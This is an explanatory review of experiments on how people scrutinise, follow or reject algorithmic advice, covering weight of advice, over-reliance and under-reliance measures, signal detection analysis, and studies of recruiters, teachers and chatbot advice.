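# What makes people scrutinise algorithmic advice: motivation, accuracy information and over-reliance

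## What it means to scrutinise an algorithm's advice

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation, forecast or classification that a computer program gives to a person who then makes the decision. A dermatologist may see a program's classification of a skin lesion before deciding on a biopsy, and a judge who rules on bail may see a score for the risk of rearrest. The program can be a formula with a few variables or a large neural network. Institutions leave the decision to a person partly because they want someone to be accountable for the outcome. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications.

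Human oversight of an algorithm is useful only if the person catches some of its errors, and often they do not. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes agreement with a wrong recommendation as the most frequent error people make in experiments on AI-assisted decisions.

Research on algorithmic advice uses two concepts that are easily confused, scrutiny and reliance. Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into judging whether a particular recommendation is right. It shows in the time they take, the information they open and the reasons they check. Reliance is following a recommendation, or moving one's answer towards it, whether or not one has checked it. A person can do both fully, by working through a recommendation line by line, finding it sound and adopting it, or do neither, by dismissing it unread.

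### The usual experiment

Most experiments borrow their design from older research on how people take advice from one another. In this design, which psychologists call the judge–advisor system, the participant is the "judge", who has the final say. For each of a series of cases, the judge answers without help, sees the advice and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the program's prediction with a written explanation. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they made another prediction and rated their confidence in it.

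The first answer serves as a baseline because it shows what the person thought before the program could influence them. However, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree, because a participant who answers "yes", sees "yes" and stays with "yes" may have relied on the program or ignored it.

In a simpler variant, participants see the advice together with the case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the step-by-step design in 20 of them and the simultaneous one in four (some used both). Showing the advice at once is closer to how much real software works, but without a baseline the experimenter cannot tell whether the advice changed any one participant's mind. The step-by-step design probably makes people look more thoughtful, and more stubborn,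 than they would be in ordinary work, because they have already worked on the case and have an answer to defend by the time the advice arrives. In a study of 531 laypeople who predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, Fogliato and colleagues, whose data Berger and colleagues reanalyse, showed some participants the program's prediction at the outset and others only after they had made their own.

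### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, experimenters usually measure reliance by the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first answer and the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. If a participant first guesses 143 pounds and then changes the guess to 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. When the advice comes from a single person picked at random, it is generally best to average it with one's own guess, which gives a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues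 summarise earlier research showing that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way.

The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a first guess of 161, advice of 163 and a final answer of 158 give −1.5. Logg and colleagues followed common practice and replaced values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The result also depends on the method of averaging. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) arrives at 0.38 for advice from a company's AI system by averaging first within each participant and then across participants. It contrasts this with a pooled regression, which gives more weight to rounds with a large gap between first forecast and advice. An average of 0.4 can mean that everybody moves 40% of the way towards the advice, or that two people in five adopt it and the rest ignore it. *Do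 Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore looks separately at how often participants changed their answer and how far they moved when they did.

The formula's main limitation for studying scrutiny is that it doesn't include the correct answer. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so participants who moved towards advice of 163 improved their estimates. Giving the same weight of 0.45 to advice of 120 would have been a mistake. Researchers can only tell whether people distinguish good advice from bad by comparing the weight they give to each.

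### Over-reliance, under-reliance and discrimination

For yes-or-no decisions, the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. Some researchers define the terms more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, over-reliance requires that the person was right at first and then switched to the program's wrong answer. This excludes participants who were wrong from the start and received the same wrong answer from the program, whom the broad definition counts as over-reliant. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broad approach, ten the narrow one and two a third, so rates from different experiments are not always comparable.

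An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. A program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and three people decide with its help. Each decision has only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision.

| | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
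| Anna | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Ben | 12 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 84 |
| Carla | 10 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 70 |

Carla follows far fewer wrong recommendations than Anna, but she makes ten fewer right decisions than someone who never checked anything. If an experiment reported only over-reliance, her result would count as a success. A person who rejected all 100 recommendations unread would have an over-reliance rate of zero and a score of 20.

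Less reliance, then, does not prove more scrutiny, because it may come from a general distrust that makes people accept less advice, good and bad alike. Ben is better than Carla at discrimination, the ability to separate right recommendations from wrong ones, regardless of how many are accepted overall. Carla still does better than chance, since a person who rejected 30 recommendations at random would on average lose 24 right ones, catch 6 wrong ones and score 62. But when there are two options, a rejection helps only if the recommendation was wrong, so rejections raise the score only when more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong. Of the recommendations they rejected, 12 of Ben's 20 were wrong, compared with 10 of Carla's 30.

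Signal detection theory, a statistical method for describing how well an observer tells signals from noise, gives each quality its own number. Berger and colleagues treat the rate of following right advice as the hit rate and the rate of following wrong advice as the false alarm rate. With z standing for the point on the standard normal curve that matches a given rate, the two numbers are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

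c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The measure d′ captures discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and c captures the general tendency to accept or reject advice. Ben follows 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong, which gives him a d′ of about 1.5. Carla follows 75% and 50%, which gives her about 0.7. Both have a negative c, which means they lean towards acceptance. Berger and colleagues apply the method only to cases in which the person first disagreed with the program, because otherwise there is no disagreement to resolve.

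Being better at telling good advice from bad always helps, but whether a person should lean towards accepting advice depends on whether they or the algorithm is right more often. In one of the data sets that Berger and colleagues analyse, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the program was right 87% of the time. They would have done better simply by accepting more of its advice, so people in this position have no particular reason to scrutinise it more.

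*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides a person's losses into those from relying on the AI too much or too little and those from relying on it on the wrong occasions. A simplified version, with a flawless judge as the benchmark, can be applied to the three people above. Anna lost 20 points, all because she never rejected a recommendation. Ben rejected the right number, 20, but lost 16 points because some of them were the wrong ones to reject. Carla rejected 30. A flawless judge who also had to reject 30 would have scored 90, so she lost 10 points by rejecting too many and another 20 by choosing badly which ones to reject.

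People can also become more accurate without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on following advice also did not differ between right and wrong recommendations. Accuracy probably rose because people followed somewhat more advice and most of it happened to be right.

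Some experiments directly record whether people check the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separately counted how often participants followed the advice, used the program's explanation and used the underlying evidence. People who expressed more reliance on the system in a questionnaire followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used its explanations a little more (0.26), but used the evidence less. Reading an explanation therefore seems to be a different act from looking at the evidence. Because the explanation comes from the same program as the recommendation, reading it is only a weak sign of scrutiny.

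### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is one of two well-known terms for how much people rely on algorithms overall. It means preferring human judgment to that of an algorithm, typically one that performs better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that writers also use the term when nobody knows which is better, or when human judgment is better, and in those cases the preference need not be a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. They ran five studies in which people chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, but people who had seen its results, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

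Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference. In the photograph experiment of Logg and colleagues, people gave the advice of 163 pounds an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. This finding conflicts less with algorithm aversion than it may seem to, because the people in the photograph experiment had not seen the algorithm err, and in the betting studies those who had seen no results mostly chose the model. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, finds modest appreciation (0.27 standard deviations) where people consider AI more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and aversion (0.50 standard deviations) elsewhere. Neither term describes how well people tell good advice from bad, so an averse person and an appreciative one may be equally bad at spotting a wrong recommendation.

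### Why people check, or do not

Most explanations of why people accept algorithmic advice uncritically start from dual-process theory, which Vasconcelos and colleagues trace to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. According to this theory, people judge in two ways, one fast, automatic and intuitive, the other slow, deliberate and tiring. The fast way relies on rules of thumb such as "the computer is usually right", which works reasonably well. Checking a recommendation requires the slow way, and people need both a reason to make that effort and the means to do it well.

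Experimenters can test this idea using the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s to explain persuasion. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. In the model, people who are motivated and able to elaborate take the central route and weigh the arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments. Motivation rises when the matter affects the person directly, and it varies with need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Ability depends on time, knowledge and freedom from distraction.

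The usual test of the model varies the quality of the arguments. If motivated readers think harder, strong arguments should persuade them more than they persuade indifferent readers, and weak arguments should persuade them less. Applied to algorithmic advice, the model implies that motivation should improve discrimination, widening the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong recommendations. A uniform fall in acceptance would not support the model. The analogy is imperfect because a persuasive message contains arguments, whereas a program often gives only a verdict. A motivated person can then rely only on their own knowledge of the case, and if that is poor, motivation alone will not help.

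Vasconcelos and colleagues prefer an economic account, in which a person chooses between relying on the program and engaging with the task by weighing the benefits of each (money, a good result) against the effort and time it takes. Engaging means either doing the task alone or verifying the program's answer. They object to the view that over-reliance is a fixed weakness of human thinking, and point out that people seldom send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss. They tested their account with mazes, in experiments that made the program's explanations easier or harder to check.

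### What a check is worth

The rates in the example above allow a rough calculation of the benefit side. Let p be the program's accuracy, w the share of wrong recommendations that a checking person rejects, and r the share of right ones that the same person rejects by mistake. Compared with accepting everything, checking gains a right decision whenever it catches an error and loses one whenever it throws out good advice:

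gain per decision = (1 − p) × w − p × r

Ben rejects 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. With a program that is 80% accurate, he gains 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, or four more right decisions in a hundred than Anna. If he kept the same rates with a program that is 60% accurate, he would gain 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. When each right decision earns a bonus, each check raises his expected earnings by 4% of the bonus with the more accurate program and 18% with the less accurate one. A person who cares only about money and effort will check if the extra money is worth the effort.

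Stakes and accuracy information (how often, or on which cases, a system is right) should therefore multiply each other's effect. With a bonus of 10 cents, Ben's check is worth 0.4 cents at 80% accuracy and 1.8 cents at 60%. With a bonus of a dollar, it is worth 4 cents and 18 cents. Suppose he won't make the effort to check for less than 5 cents. Raising the bonus from 10 cents to a dollar and telling him that the program is 60% accurate, not 80% as he believed, will together make him check, but neither change will be enough alone.

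By the same arithmetic, a high accuracy figure should reduce checking. For someone with Ben's rates, the gain from checking falls to zero when the program is about 86% accurate (w/(w + r)). At 90% the gain is −0.03, so checking leaves him with fewer right decisions even if it takes no effort, and a larger bonus gives him more reason to accept the advice unchecked. The decision to check depends on how accurate people believe the program is. A stated figure of 80% should discourage checking in someone who had assumed 60% and encourage it in someone who had assumed 95%, so an experiment that compares a stated figure with no figure could find either more checking or less.

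The calculation assumes that people know how well they check, which few do, and that their rates stay the same when the program gets worse or the stakes go up. The multiplication applies to the value of a check, but the number of people who check depends on how reluctance to make the effort varies among them. Once nearly everybody is checking, neither money nor information can raise that number much.

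The elaboration likelihood model suggests that an accuracy figure should influence reliance most when little is at stake, because an unmotivated reader may take "95% accurate" as a cue to accept the advice, while a motivated one examines the recommendation itself. On the cost-benefit account, the figure matters little at very low stakes, when checking is not worth the effort however accurate the algorithm is. It matters more as the bonus grows and the figure begins to affect whether checking is worthwhile. Only an experiment that varies both motivation and accuracy information can distinguish the two patterns.

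## How people treat good and bad advice when nothing prompts them to check

Four sets of experiments show how people treat advice when they have little encouragement to check it, which provides a baseline for judging whether a bonus or an accuracy figure improves checking. Two sets offered small bonuses and another gave explanations, but nothing else encouraged people to check. People received a mixture of right and wrong recommendations in three sets and only wrong ones in the fourth. All four also compared advice labelled as an algorithm's with identical advice labelled as coming from people.

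### Counting people in photographs

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three online experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs. Each participant saw ten photographs of between 15 and 5,000 people. Five were hard, and the five easy ones were enlarged quarters of the hard ones. Participants gave an estimate before and after seeing advice that supposedly came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct.

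In the first experiment, each of the 530 participants saw only one of the two labels. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice (how far people moved from their own guess towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them) by 0.11 on easy photographs, and by another 0.04 on hard ones. In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels. The algorithm label made no reliable difference on easy photographs, but the extra weight on hard ones was again about 0.04. Participants also moved further towards advice from either source when the photograph was hard, which is sensible when their own guess is poor and the advice is right.

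To test how people respond to errors, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice in their third experiment wrong by doubling the correct number. Participants gave the wrong advice less weight. The weight fell by 0.11 when the advice was labelled as coming from a crowd and by a little over 0.14 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The researchers conclude that people penalise algorithms more for bad advice.

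However, the algorithm's advice lost more weight when it was wrong because it started with more, and it still had more influence than the crowd's. The reported coefficients imply that, on easy photographs, people gave right advice about 0.09 more weight when it came from the "algorithm" than when the same advice came from the "crowd", and wrong advice about 0.06 more.

Difficulty mattered more than the label. People gave a doubled number less weight than the correct one when the photograph showed a small crowd, but about the same weight when it showed a large crowd. This gap in weight was 0.146 smaller on the harder, large-crowd photographs, which was enough to eliminate it under either label.

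Even on easy photographs, wrong advice can make estimates worse despite its lower weight. If a photograph shows 100 people and someone first guesses 80, giving correct advice of 100 a weight of 0.5 moves their estimate to 90. Giving doubled advice of 200 a weight of only 0.36 moves it to 123, further from the truth than their first guess.

The lower weight also doesn't prove that people examined the advice. In the example, the correct advice is 20 away from the first guess and the doubled advice is 120 away. Someone who distrusts any number far from their own would give the doubled advice less weight without looking at the photograph again. On the hard photographs, many first guesses were probably so far off that the correct number seemed as surprising as its double.

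### Word puzzles with plausible wrong answers

Many real errors look more plausible than a doubled number. In a word-association experiment, 154 people recruited online each solved 18 puzzles from the remote associates test, which asks for one word that goes with three others. For "base", "room" and "bowling", the answer is "ball". Participants answered before and after seeing advice, which they believed came either from an algorithm trained on similar puzzles or from the consensus of other people. Half of the advice was wrong, but each wrong answer fitted two of the three words. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", the right answer was "bow" and the wrong suggestion was "hair", which goes with "cross" and "tie" but not with "rain".

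People who saw the algorithm label changed their answer in 31% of cases, compared with 18% for those who saw the crowd label. They changed more often for both good and bad advice. The algorithm group's final answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 80% for the crowd group. At first sight, the label seems to have made people follow more advice and do worse as a result.

Most of that difference in accuracy, though, was there before the advice appeared. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct the first answers of each group:

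| | Algorithm label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 59% | 73% |
| Final answer right | 67% | 80% |
| Right first answers that people changed | 6% | 3% |
| Wrong first answers that people changed | 68% | 60% |
| Wrong first answers that people put right | 27% | 33% |

Both groups' accuracy rose by about seven percentage points between the first answer and the last. The algorithm group changed more answers largely because it had more wrong ones to change. A smaller effect in the same direction remains. People with the algorithm label abandoned right answers a little more often and corrected wrong ones a little less often. The algorithm group was also less accurate in the original analysis, which adjusted for first answers and other differences.

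The reconstruction cannot show why the first answers differed. Random assignment may have put weaker solvers in the algorithm group, or people who expected an algorithm's help may have tried less hard before it arrived.

People's confidence rose more when advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd, even when their confidence in their first answer and the quality of the advice were equal. They were about as confident after wrong advice labelled "algorithm" as after right advice labelled "crowd". With the same label, they were somewhat less confident after wrong advice than after right advice, so they did not miss the errors entirely.

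A changed answer is also a rough measure of reliance here, because participants who changed their answer had not necessarily adopted a suggested one. Only a third of the puzzles came with a suggested word automatically. In another third, participants saw a probability that their first answer was right, and in the rest they could buy a suggestion for ten cents.

### Screening job applications

Neither of these experiments shows how people would have decided without advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 1,403 participants in total, that each included a group without advice. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. After practising on two CVs with feedback, they compared 16 two-page CVs with a list of criteria and judged each applicant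 suitable or unsuitable. Half of the applicants met the criteria. The advice was a rating of each applicant from a supposed prescreening, and 75% of the ratings were right.

The first two experiments attributed the prescreening to either a colleague or an AI system. The other three always attributed it to an AI system and gave some participants explanations of the advice. The percentages below show how many decisions were correct, averaged across the stated sources and across advice with and without explanations.

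| Participants and comparison | Time per CV | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students, AI or human label | 45 seconds | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 242 personnel employees, AI or human label | 45 seconds | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| 328 students, with or without heatmaps | 60 seconds | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| 143 students, with or without heatmaps | No limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
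| 320 students, with or without bar charts | 60 seconds | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Subtracting the last column from 100% gives the over-reliance rates, which run from 37% to 44%. But these rates exaggerate the influence of the advice, because many people would have made the same mistake without it. In the first experiment, people who received wrong advice made the wrong decision 42% of the time, compared with 32% for people without advice. Wrong advice therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 42 errors per hundred decisions. Across the five experiments, it raised the error rate by 9 to 12 percentage points.

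Right advice helped by only 3 to 8 points, but there was three times as much of it as wrong advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In four of the five experiments, people with advice did not do significantly better overall than people without it. In the other, which was the first to use heatmaps, only those who received explanations did. Although participants read the CVs, no group with advice reached an average of 75%, the score from accepting every rating without opening a CV. In the first experiment, participants overruled more than a third of the advice.

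In the first experiment, someone who ignored the advice and judged each CV as well as the no-advice group would happen to agree with 68% of the right recommendations and 32% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell right from wrong recommendations, of about 0.94. Participants who saw the advice agreed with 73% and 42%, which gives 0.80. In the other four experiments, too, d′ was slightly lower with advice than if people had ignored it. Group averages hide differences between individuals, so the small deficit may mean little. But people moved towards the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and there is no sign that seeing it led them to examine it and sort good advice from bad.

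Despite their professional experience, the personnel employees did no better with wrong advice than the students. The source of the advice also made little difference. Students did slightly better with advice from the supposed colleague, but this difference disappeared once Cecil and colleagues allowed for attitudes to AI and other characteristics. The employees showed no such difference.

Explanations also failed to reduce over-reliance. The heatmaps coloured the words in the CV that the system supposedly found important. Some participants found them overwhelming and complained of time pressure, so Cecil and colleagues removed the time limit, but over-reliance did not fall. They then tried a simpler display, with a bar for each criterion that was green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. This should have made some errors easy to spot, such as an applicant rated unsuitable when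 all the bars were green. Overall accuracy was 74.3% with the bars and 72.6% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who received wrong advice were no better at rejecting it when they had the bars, but they were more confident in their decisions.

Participants also rated how useful and trustworthy each piece of advice was. On average they rated wrong advice lower than right advice, but when they had followed a wrong recommendation, they rated it about as highly as a right one they had followed. This suggests that they had not noticed the error, rather than that they had noticed it and deferred to the system anyway. As Cecil and colleagues acknowledge, participants knew that their decisions had no real consequences, so they may have had little motivation to check the advice more carefully.

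### Teachers and a wrong grade

An experiment with Greek teachers made the error much easier to see. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise in their own subject with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list next to the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the 5 too harsh (the fair grade was 8), and others saw only one, which made it too lenient (the fair grade was 2). The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system, and each teacher then gave their own grade.

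The outcome measure was the difference between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would score 3, and one who fully corrected it would score 0.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (5, fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Grade too lenient (5, fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less if they believed the grades came from an AI system. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The AI label made no reliable difference when grades were too lenient, but this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, which includes an effect as large as the adjusted one for harsh grades (0.30). An analysis of both groups together gives better evidence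 that the direction of the error mattered, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

The label had a smaller effect than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Under both labels, teachers' final grades were on average well over a point from the fair grade, even though they could see the marked answers. Under both labels, they were also further off when the grade they were shown was too generous. Some teachers may have given partial credit for answers marked as incorrect, which would raise their grades and make a fair grade of 2 seem too low to them.

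It is unclear why the AI label protected harsh grades in particular. Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the initial grader's ability, sense of responsibility and other qualities, and they attribute much of the effect to how competent the strict AI seemed. But their account is inconsistent. In one passage, teachers rate the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case. In another, the AI label is associated with higher perceived ability in the harsh case. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have adjusted them to fit the grade they had just given.

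In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The results fit that interpretation, since teachers expressed a low opinion of the AI and still left more of its harsh error in place. But nobody measured how carefully they looked at the exercise.

The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because the confidence intervals of some groups overlap with those of their counterparts. The contrast between harsh and lenient grades also needs to be replicated, because the experiment's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes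 a comparison of human and AI graders among 600 teachers but does not mention the direction of the error.

### Why the photographs and the word puzzles seem to disagree

In both the photograph and word-puzzle experiments, wrong advice had more influence when people thought it came from an algorithm. The findings seem to conflict partly because the main results use different comparisons. For the photographs, Bogert and colleagues compared right with wrong advice under the same label and found that influence dropped more steeply for the algorithm, which seems to show that people are hard on algorithms that give bad advice. The main word-puzzle result compares the two labels and seems to show that people are easy on them.

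How easily people can see the errors probably explains much of the rest. Advice of 30 is plainly wrong for a photograph of 15 people, but when a photograph shows thousands, nobody can see at a glance whether the advice is right or double the true number. The penalty disappeared for those larger crowds. The puzzle experiment resembles the hard photographs more than the easy ones, because a solution such as "hair" looks good until one tries it with "rain".

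Both tasks have a correct answer, so that alone cannot explain the difference, but one answer is easier to check. Counting thousands of people is impractical, while testing a suggested word takes a few seconds, because one only has to combine it with each of the three others. Even when checking is easy, people do not always catch errors. The teachers only had to count the answers marked as correct, yet most of the error in the grade often remained.

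Feedback does not distinguish the two experiments either, since neither seems to have told participants after each case whether the advice had been right. This lack of feedback helps to explain why both differ from the betting studies on algorithm aversion, in which people had seen the model err, whereas people looking at a photograph or a puzzle have to discover errors on their own.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of feedback. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group, and the students learned the correct answer after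 each conversation. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's initial answer. It persuaded 95% of students in the always-right group, 80% in the half-right group and 61% in the always-wrong group.

When the students received no feedback, the chatbot's record made no such difference. Summarising their experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a reliable chatbot 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People who can judge an adviser only by its arguments may therefore never discover that it is always wrong.

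Feedback made students trust the bad chatbot less, but there was no evidence that it helped them tell true claims from false ones. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, the chatbot persuaded 82% of students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the elaboration likelihood model, an unreliable adviser should make people think harder about each claim, which would give true claims an advantage. Jones and colleagues tested this prediction and did not find the advantage.

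These results come from persuasive conversations, which differ greatly from advice given as a single number or word on a screen. The instructions also warned the students that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically. Despite this general reminder, they could not tell a good adviser from a bad one without feedback.

### Evidence of checking

Weight of advice, changed answers and hiring decisions measure how much people rely on advice, not how closely they scrutinise it. Comparing responses to right and wrong advice also shows whether people treat the two differently, but as the photographs show, they may do so without scrutinising the advice. Ratings of confidence and quality measure a third thing, people's opinion of the advice.

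The grading experiment offers somewhat better indirect evidence of checking. A recruiter who rejects a wrong rating by chance or out of general distrust is automatically right. A teacher who distrusts a 5 must still work out whether the fair grade is higher or lower, so a full correction suggests that the teacher looked at the marked answers. But a teacher who left the 5 unchanged may also have read everything and deferred to the first grader. Because every grade was wrong, the experiment cannot show how often teachers would have changed a correct one.

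Bogert and colleagues recorded time, which is a more direct measure of effort. In their first experiment, people who received advice from the "algorithm" spent slightly less time on their initial estimates than people who received it from the "crowd", and were more confident in them. Neither difference appeared on the first photograph, before people had seen any advice. This is consistent with people making less effort once they expect an algorithm's help, which could also explain the weaker first answers in the word puzzles. However, the difference in time was only just significant, and the time was recorded before people saw the advice, so it doesn't measure how much they checked it.

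*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports an experiment in which participants took longer to accept algorithmic advice than human advice, but agreed with both equally often. The analysis assumes that people gradually accumulate evidence and decide when it reaches a threshold. The threshold was higher for algorithmic advice, while evidence accumulated at the same rate for both sources. Participants apparently wanted more evidence before they accepted or rejected an algorithm's recommendation, a difference that would not have shown up if the experiment had recorded only their final decisions.

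## Gamified tasks and accuracy information tested together

People in the experiments described so far had little reason to check the advice and little information about when it might be wrong. Eisbach, Langer and Hertel (2023), in *Optimizing human-AI collaboration*, tried to change both. They used gamification, which means adding game elements such as points, levels or a story to a task, to raise people's motivation. They also gave people information about the AI system's accuracy. They tested the two changes separately and together, so their experiment is relevant to the cost-benefit prediction that motivation and accuracy information multiply each other's effect.

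### The personnel selection experiment

Eisbach and colleagues noted that people who work with an AI system often make worse decisions than the system would alone, and that making its recommendations more transparent has not solved the problem. Drawing on dual-process theory, they proposed that people handle recommendations partly by rules of thumb, and so trust the system too much or too little. If so, people should make better decisions when they think about each recommendation more deliberately, and the researchers expected both motivation and accuracy information to encourage this.

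The 337 participants did a simulated personnel selection task online, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Because researchers decide what such a system recommends, they know which recommendations are good and can examine responses to good and bad ones separately. Some participants did a gamified version of the task, and some received additional information from the system about its accuracy.

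Both the game and accuracy information improved the decisions people made with the system. The game mainly led people to make more use of high-quality recommendations. Accuracy information improved their use of both high-quality and low-quality recommendations, which presumably means that they relied more on the good ones and less on the bad ones. Combining the game with accuracy information brought no additional improvement. Eisbach and colleagues' abstract gives the direction of these effects but no effect sizes or separate figures for each group, so readers cannot judge from it whether the effects were large enough to matter to an employer.

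### Better use of good advice, and the bad advice that remains

To illustrate what such a pattern would mean for discrimination, suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and people with neither a game nor accuracy information follow 75% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that adding either a game or accuracy information raises the share of right recommendations followed to 85%, but only accuracy information lowers the share of wrong ones followed, to 40%.

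| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Game only | 68 | 10 | 78 | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy information only | 68 | 8 | 80 | 1.29 | −0.39 |

In this example, the game improves discrimination (d′) by widening the gap between the two rates. It also makes people more willing to accept advice in general, as the more negative c shows. Their over-reliance rate stays at 50%, so they make eight more right decisions only because they reject less good advice. That would help an employer who wanted fewer suitable applicants turned away despite a correct recommendation, but not one who kept a person in the process to catch the system's mistakes. Even with accuracy information, people make only 80 right decisions, the same number as if they had accepted every recommendation without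 reading it.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that motivated people will make more use of good advice and be warier of bad advice. People who played the game made more use of good advice but showed little sign of becoming warier of bad advice.

One possible reason is that confirming a good recommendation is easier than refuting a bad one. Someone who checks a good recommendation against the application finds facts that support it. To reject a bad one, they must notice that something is missing or does not fit, and then trust their own judgment over the system's. Extra effort might therefore help mostly when the advice is good.

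The game may also have made people both more willing to follow the system and more careful in checking its advice. Greater willingness would have led them to accept more recommendations, good and bad, while closer checking would have led them to reject more of the bad ones. Together, the two effects would raise the use of good advice and leave the use of bad advice about the same.

The experiment may simply have measured the response to bad advice less precisely. In the CV-screening experiments described earlier, right ratings outnumbered wrong ones three to one. If Eisbach and colleagues used a similar mix, each participant's response to bad advice was measured from far fewer decisions, and an equally large improvement would have been harder to detect. A clear effect for one kind of advice and no clear effect for the other does not establish that the two effects differ.

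Participants followed more of the good recommendations when the task was a game, so those without the game must have been rejecting or neglecting a fair amount of sound advice. This also complicates the idea that people simply trust AI systems too much. If participants without the game had mostly been accepting recommendations unread, they would already have been following nearly all the good ones, and a game could hardly have raised that number.

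### Whether the two effects multiply

If the cost-benefit account is right, the game and accuracy information together should improve decisions by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose people make 60% of decisions correctly with neither change, 66% with the game and 68% with accuracy information. With both, they would reach 74% if the two effects added up, more than 74% if the effects multiplied, and about 68% if the game added nothing to accuracy information.

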